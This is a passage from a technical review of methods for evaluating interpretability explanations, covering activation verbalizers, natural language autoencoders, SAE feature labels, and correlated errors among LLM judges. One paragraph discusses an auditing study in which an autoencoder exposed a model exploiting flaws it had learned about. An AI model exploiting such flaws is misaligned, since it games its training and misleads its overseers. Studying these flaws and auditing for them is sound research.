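Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims without becoming less informative on this measure, although it was slightly worse at predicting the target model's behaviour for Qwen and Apertus. Most of its claims are still unsupported. It isn't clear why Flow-NLA helps, because the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also use a single judge model, so any gap in its knowledge would affect the percentages.

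### Rewarding true claims directly

A more direct remedy is to have another model check the claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones in the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When Opus did this from the start of training, the verbalizer learned to make vague claims, which are hard to get wrong but not very useful. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, it wrote about an "academic event or presentation announcement".

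In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had one model reconstruct the original text from the activations and gave only that text to a second model, which answered questions about it. This makes it easier to tell which step caused a mistake. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, details, names and numbers. Their system recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and the details up to 9.3 points more often.

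In both studies, the same model provided rewards during training and measured the improvement. Bazzani and Mossing used Opus 4.8, and Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for their main results. The same circularity arises when LINE and CoSy share an image generator. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed it by using GPT-4.1-mini to score a separate test on unfamiliar texts, where their system also invented fewer patient names in clinical summaries.

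### Copying the text instead of describing the activations

A description can also get a high score by quoting the input. Since the reconstructor is a copy of the target model, it can run the quoted words through its own layers and get similar activations. Every quotation may be accurate, but readers learn little about the model that they couldn't have learned from the input itself.

Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the single-token version. To test how well copying alone could score, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Copied text can therefore account for about four fifths of the score without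 describing the model's processing.

Copying didn't necessarily produce four fifths of the score, because the descriptions also contained other information. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider it a major problem at present, since the 12-token version did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their tests. But 0.64 is a much harder baseline to beat than 0, and researchers can measure this baseline for any NLA.

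Their other results also show that the FVE is an imperfect guide to usefulness. All the abilities they tested improved in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how the target model had solved a maths problem and when a passage from a book had been written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may help reconstruction less than other details do, so the verbalizer gradually leaves it out.

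### Whose knowledge does the description contain?

The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, which it can use to fill gaps, just as an image generator does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two methods that are older than NLAs and don't use a reconstructor. Patchscopes inserts activations into a language model without training it further, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about them.

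In a common test, the verbalizer receives activations from a text about, say, the United States and must name the country's currency. For comparison, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. Llama 3.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly this way across six topics, matching LIT and beating Patchscopes, which scored 38%. Ministral, also without activations, beat both methods. A verbalizer can thus pass this test by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

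Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the verbalizer had never seen. The target model learned the facts, but both methods got every question about them wrong. Next, they paired a verbalizer that had learned about such people with a target model that hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, because the target's activations couldn't contain the answers, but LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

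In a third experiment, both models were trained on the invented facts. LIT's accuracy averaged 24% over the six attributes, compared with 27% when only the verbalizer was trained on them. Training the target model on the facts too seems to have made little difference. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but guessing doesn't explain why training the target didn't help.

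NLAs may do better, because their training rewards descriptions that depend on the activations. Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence for this. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language or age group of a text's author, or when the text was written. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer never saw the text, so the clues must have come from the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the answers much better from the text alone, so they weren't completely hidden, but the NLA did reveal something that Qwen3-8B couldn't report when asked.

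The auditing result is harder to interpret. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws it was exploiting. The NLA's training data didn't mention that study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a sign that the NLA can reveal what the model has learned. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too. It could have recognised the odd behaviour from the activations and added the reference to the study from what it had already learned.

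This may not matter much to an auditor, because the memory comes from the model under investigation, but it does matter if the auditor wants to know what the model was processing at that moment. Researchers could test for it by taking activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 that had never encountered the study and giving them to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the verbalizer would be supplying that information itself.

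## Can evaluators check each other?

Adding a second evaluator is a precaution against gaps in the first. For example, SigLIP rates real photographs, so an image generator's trouble with drawing white areas doesn't affect SigLIP's scores. If two evaluators fail on different concepts, they will seldom give the same wrong answer, so a verdict they share deserves more trust than a verdict from either one alone. The check also takes little work, because nobody has to label anything.

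Psychologists faced this problem earlier, since they can't look up a person's true sociability either. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and compares the correlations. For example, the traits might be sociability and diligence, and the methods a questionnaire and ratings by colleagues. The two measures of sociability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than the sociability questionnaire does with the diligence questionnaire. If the two questionnaires correlate more strongly, the scores may depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on either trait.

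Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted the methods to be as different as possible. Two similar questionnaires can agree because they share a flaw, such as when people flatter themselves on both. Their agreement shows that the answers are repeatable, but not that they are right. Two language models that judge the same passages are like two such questionnaires, while a language model and a human rater differ more from each other.

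Measuring several traits matters here too, because two evaluators might agree if both give high scores to explanations that name common concepts. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the two scores correlate more strongly with each other than either does with how common the concept is.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two evaluators answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage fits an explanation, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and both are right in 64%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and 5.9% of the verdicts they agree on (4/68) are wrong.

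Errors are often correlated, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate at which two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ make the same mistake:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false claims that both models accept, but it holds for any yes-or-no errors. If both error rates are 20%, the formula gives $0.04+0.16\rho$.

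| Error correlation | Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 68% | 76% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

With full correlation, the second evaluator adds nothing. The table also shows that agreement becomes less informative as it rises. An agreement rate of 84% could equally come from two independent evaluators that are each wrong 8.8% of the time, and then only 0.9% of their agreed verdicts would be wrong. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how reliable the agreed verdicts are.

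Shared coverage gaps are one source of correlation between evaluators' errors. Suppose two evaluators always fail on the same tenth of the concepts and make independent errors 11% of the time on the rest. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. Within the shared gap, they always agree on the wrong verdict, while on the other concepts only 1.5% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

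### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

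Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. The percentages can't be used directly in the formula above, because they describe whether two models choose the same wrong answer, and two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match.

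Shared mistakes distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had given the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. For plain yes-or-no answers, it reduces to

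$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For the evaluators that agree 84% of the time in the table, $k$ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

All nine judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Self-preference can therefore extend to other models that make similar mistakes. The researchers also found that mistakes become more alike as models become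 more capable. Both studies used models that are now old, but this trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

Models' errors are still correlated when their judgments are read from their activations instead of their answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims with known answers and compared each model's output with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the activations. After the outputs were adjusted to accept claims as often as the probes did, two probes both accepted 9.1% of the false claims on average, compared with 13.3% for two outputs. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since the correlation between errors was similar for probes (0.28) and outputs (0.25).

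Pairing models from different families helped only a little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

The earlier arithmetic makes this less surprising. If two evaluators are each wrong 20% of the time, the same drop in correlation reduces the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong from 12.3% to 10.7%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 8.2%. A more accurate second evaluator can therefore help more than one that differs more from the first.

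Judges with different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which only return a probability for each permitted answer, with three ordinary language-model judges. The test used about 5,000 gradings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had also graded. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

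There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the Decider is a fine-tuned language model (Qwen3.8-27B), so it differs from the other judges more in its output than in its origin. Second, an "error" here means a departure from the human grade, but the people and the models worked from different instructions. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades than the people did, possibly because they interpreted the grades differently.

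The models in these studies answered exam questions, judged claims or graded texts. None scored explanations of units, and errors may be less correlated when the task is to recognise a concept in a passage. Explanation scores also depend partly on the network's real activations, which no evaluator can get wrong. The studies are still a good reason to measure whether evaluators' errors are independent instead of assuming they are.

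### Consensus as a stand-in for correctness

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses consensus as a proxy for reliability to find faulty SAE features and faulty explanations. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explain every feature. The system scores each explanation with fuzzing, detection and a third metric, which uses a text-embedding model to check whether the explanation is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others.

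To measure agreement between the explainers, DECODE splits their explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group $C_k$ gets the score

$$S_k=\frac{|E_k|-1}{2}\sum_{j\in C_k}w_j,$$

where $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in the group, and $w_j$ is 1 divided by the number of phrases that phrase $j$'s explainer wrote. The consensus score is the sum over all groups, divided by three. If each explainer writes a single phrase and all three mean "legal language", the score is 1. If one of them writes "names of courts" instead, it falls to 0.33.

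These methods are not very different from one another by Campbell and Fiske's standard. Llama does both the fuzzing and the detection, and it also writes one of the three explanations. All three explainers work from texts that activate the feature, so their explanations can agree on something those texts merely happen to share.

Three experts used the system to sort 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B into five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy" (activating on unrelated texts). Each expert gave final labels to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier used these labels to sort the rest. For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule that used only the scores and other automatic measures.

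They checked the results on 233 features that one of them had labelled after reading the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The rule identified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. However, the rule recognised 84% of the well-explained features, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts' sessions.

Averaged over the five categories, the experts' F1-scores were between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the rule's 0.36. The classifier was largely responsible for these low scores, since the experts' handmade labels alone scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The rule was also lenient, accepting features with an average score above 0.35 even though guessing gives 0.5 on each metric. A stricter threshold would probably have rejected more noisy features.

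The result is a reason not to rely on scores alone, even when they come from several metrics. But the study doesn't report whether explanations with high consensus were right more often, so it leaves the system's main assumption untested.

Consensus can also influence the people checking it. One expert read the consensus phrases before the example texts. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert later noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts first and didn't have this problem.

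### Two scores for the same labels

The same examples can mislead every explainer at once. If the images that activate a unit most strongly show cats in cardboard boxes, several models may agree on "cat" even though the unit responds to the boxes. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by pairing each strongly activating image $x^+$ with a similar image $x^-$ that activates the unit only weakly, such as a cat without a box. They then remove what the two have in common:

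$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector CLIP produces for an image, scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the first image's component in the direction of the second to remove, from none (0) to all (1). The method sums the remainders from 30 pairs, weighting images with higher activations more heavily, and picks the label that best fits the total.

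Bouanani and colleagues scored the labels both with generated images and with SigLIP's ratings of real photographs, so their results show whether the two evaluators rank methods alike. The table averages scores over two image classifiers and two SAEs, with 200 units from each. All methods chose labels from the same list of class names. The generated-image score is a unit's average activation on the generated images, as a share of its highest activation on real ones.

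| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC with generated images | Correlation with SigLIP's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |

Contrastive Semantic Projection ranks above CLIP-Dissect, and CLIP-Dissect above SemanticLens, on all three scores. Linear Explanations ranks third on the first score but first on the last. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because Contrastive Semantic Projection had higher activation than Linear Explanations, and lower correlation, on all four sets of units.

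The agreement on the other three methods is useful evidence, but the evaluators are not fully independent. SigLIP and CLIP were both trained to match images with captions from the web. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, use CLIP's text encoder to process their prompts. If CLIP represents a phrase incorrectly, the error could affect both the method that chooses the label and the images generated from it.

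Linear Explanations has its own advantage on the last score, the SigLIP correlation, which comes from the same paper. Both take a unit's whole range of activations into account, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that this suits the method to the score. Average activation on generated images is instead highest for labels that bring a unit close to its peak.

The formula changes along with the model, as it did in the comparison of CoSy and SigLIP on LINE's labels, so either could explain the disagreement. Researchers could test which one does by calculating the unit's average activation on the real photographs that SigLIP scores highest for each label. If Linear Explanations still came third, the formula would probably be responsible, but if it came first, the choice of model would matter.

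For an SAE trained on images of skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator, and their only evaluator was DermLIP, a model trained on dermatology images and text. With a list of eight diagnoses to choose from, CLIP-Dissect now came first (0.215), and the standard form of Contrastive Semantic Projection came last (0.122). The researchers plausibly suggest that the paired images were so similar that subtracting one from the other removed much of the useful content. But DermLIP may also recognise some diagnoses better than others, and a single evaluator can't show which explanation is right.

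### Swapping explainers and judges

Pairing every explainer with every judge shows how much a result depends on each. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, did this for a finding about dominant features, which account for the largest share of an SAE's total activation. In their test, a judge reads an explanation and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others.

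They repeated the test on six of these SAEs with two explainers and two judges. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was for dominant features.

| Explainer | Mistral-7B as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.26 | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.25 | 18.84 |

Dominant features did worse in all four combinations, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one model. But the gap averaged about 15 points when one model filled both roles and less than 4 when two models split them. The gap was almost six times as large when GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles as when it only wrote explanations.

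A model may find it easier to apply its own explanations, and this advantage may be larger for the less dominant features. Six SAEs are too few to be sure, and these six aren't typical. With the original explainer and judge, their gap was far above the benchmark's average of about 2 points.

Zhang and Wang also checked the finding without a language model. They trained 210 SAEs on artificial data whose concepts they had defined, and measured how consistently each feature activated on a single concept. Dominant features were again less consistent, by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference is small, and artificial data may not behave like text, but this check comes closer to the different kind of method Campbell and Fiske asked for.

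### Dividing the work between people and a generator

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest an F1-score that takes recall from human raters and precision from generated images. This looks like a natural way to combine the two, because people and image generators probably have quite different weaknesses.

However, this isn't a cross-check. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it measures two traits, recall and precision, with one method each, so the raters' answers can't contradict the generator. Suppose a unit that responds only to songbirds is labelled "bird", and the generator draws only songbirds. The raters correctly find a recall of 1, the generated images wrongly suggest a precision of 1, and the F1-score is therefore 1.

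The two methods would check each other if people also looked at the generated images and removed those that don't show the concept. With 50 images and three raters per image, this would take 150 ratings per explanation and cost about 60 cents at the rate Oikarinen paid online workers. Removing those images would give a label such as "white areas" a fairer test. It wouldn't solve the songbird problem, because each picture does show a bird, so the raters would also have to say whether the pictures cover the whole concept.

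### What disagreement can reveal

When two evaluators give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. When they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong, so disagreements are good cases for people to label. If the two evaluators that are each wrong 20% of the time make independent errors, they disagree in 32% of cases. Once people have labeled those cases correctly, only 4% of all verdicts are wrong. With an error correlation of 0.5, people have only 16% of cases to label, but 12% of all verdicts remain wrong.

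Disagreement exposes 80% of each evaluator's errors in the first case and 40% in the second. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two probes exposed an average of 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe.

To find the remaining errors, people can label a random sample of the agreed verdicts. In a sample of 200, about 12 should be wrong if the two evaluators are independent and about 29 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Even a sample of this size is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. Sorting the errors by topic would then show whether the evaluators share a coverage gap.

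Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Researchers could adapt this to explanations by asking judges whether a passage fits an explanation and, separately, whether it fails to fit.

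But a judge that doesn't recognise a concept may well give consistent but wrong answers, "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. On three of the four datasets in the original experiments, contradictory answers revealed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors.

Disagreement between two metrics is harder to interpret, because the two can accurately measure different things. On two SAEs, Zhang and Wang's ranking test showed gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points between dominant and other features, while a common yes-or-no test showed almost no gap. Another of their experiments suggests why. They defined 80 artificial features that respond strongly to one kind of text and moderately to another, and wrote two explanations for each, one correct and one with the two strengths swapped. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while no yes-or-no method did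 so for more than 22.

The same texts count as active under both explanations, so a yes-or-no test is unlikely to tell them apart. The experiment favours the ranking test, which Zhang and Wang designed to detect differences in strength, but that doesn't make the ranking test better for every purpose. The experiment could show what the yes-or-no tests miss only because the researchers had decided in advance which explanations were correct.
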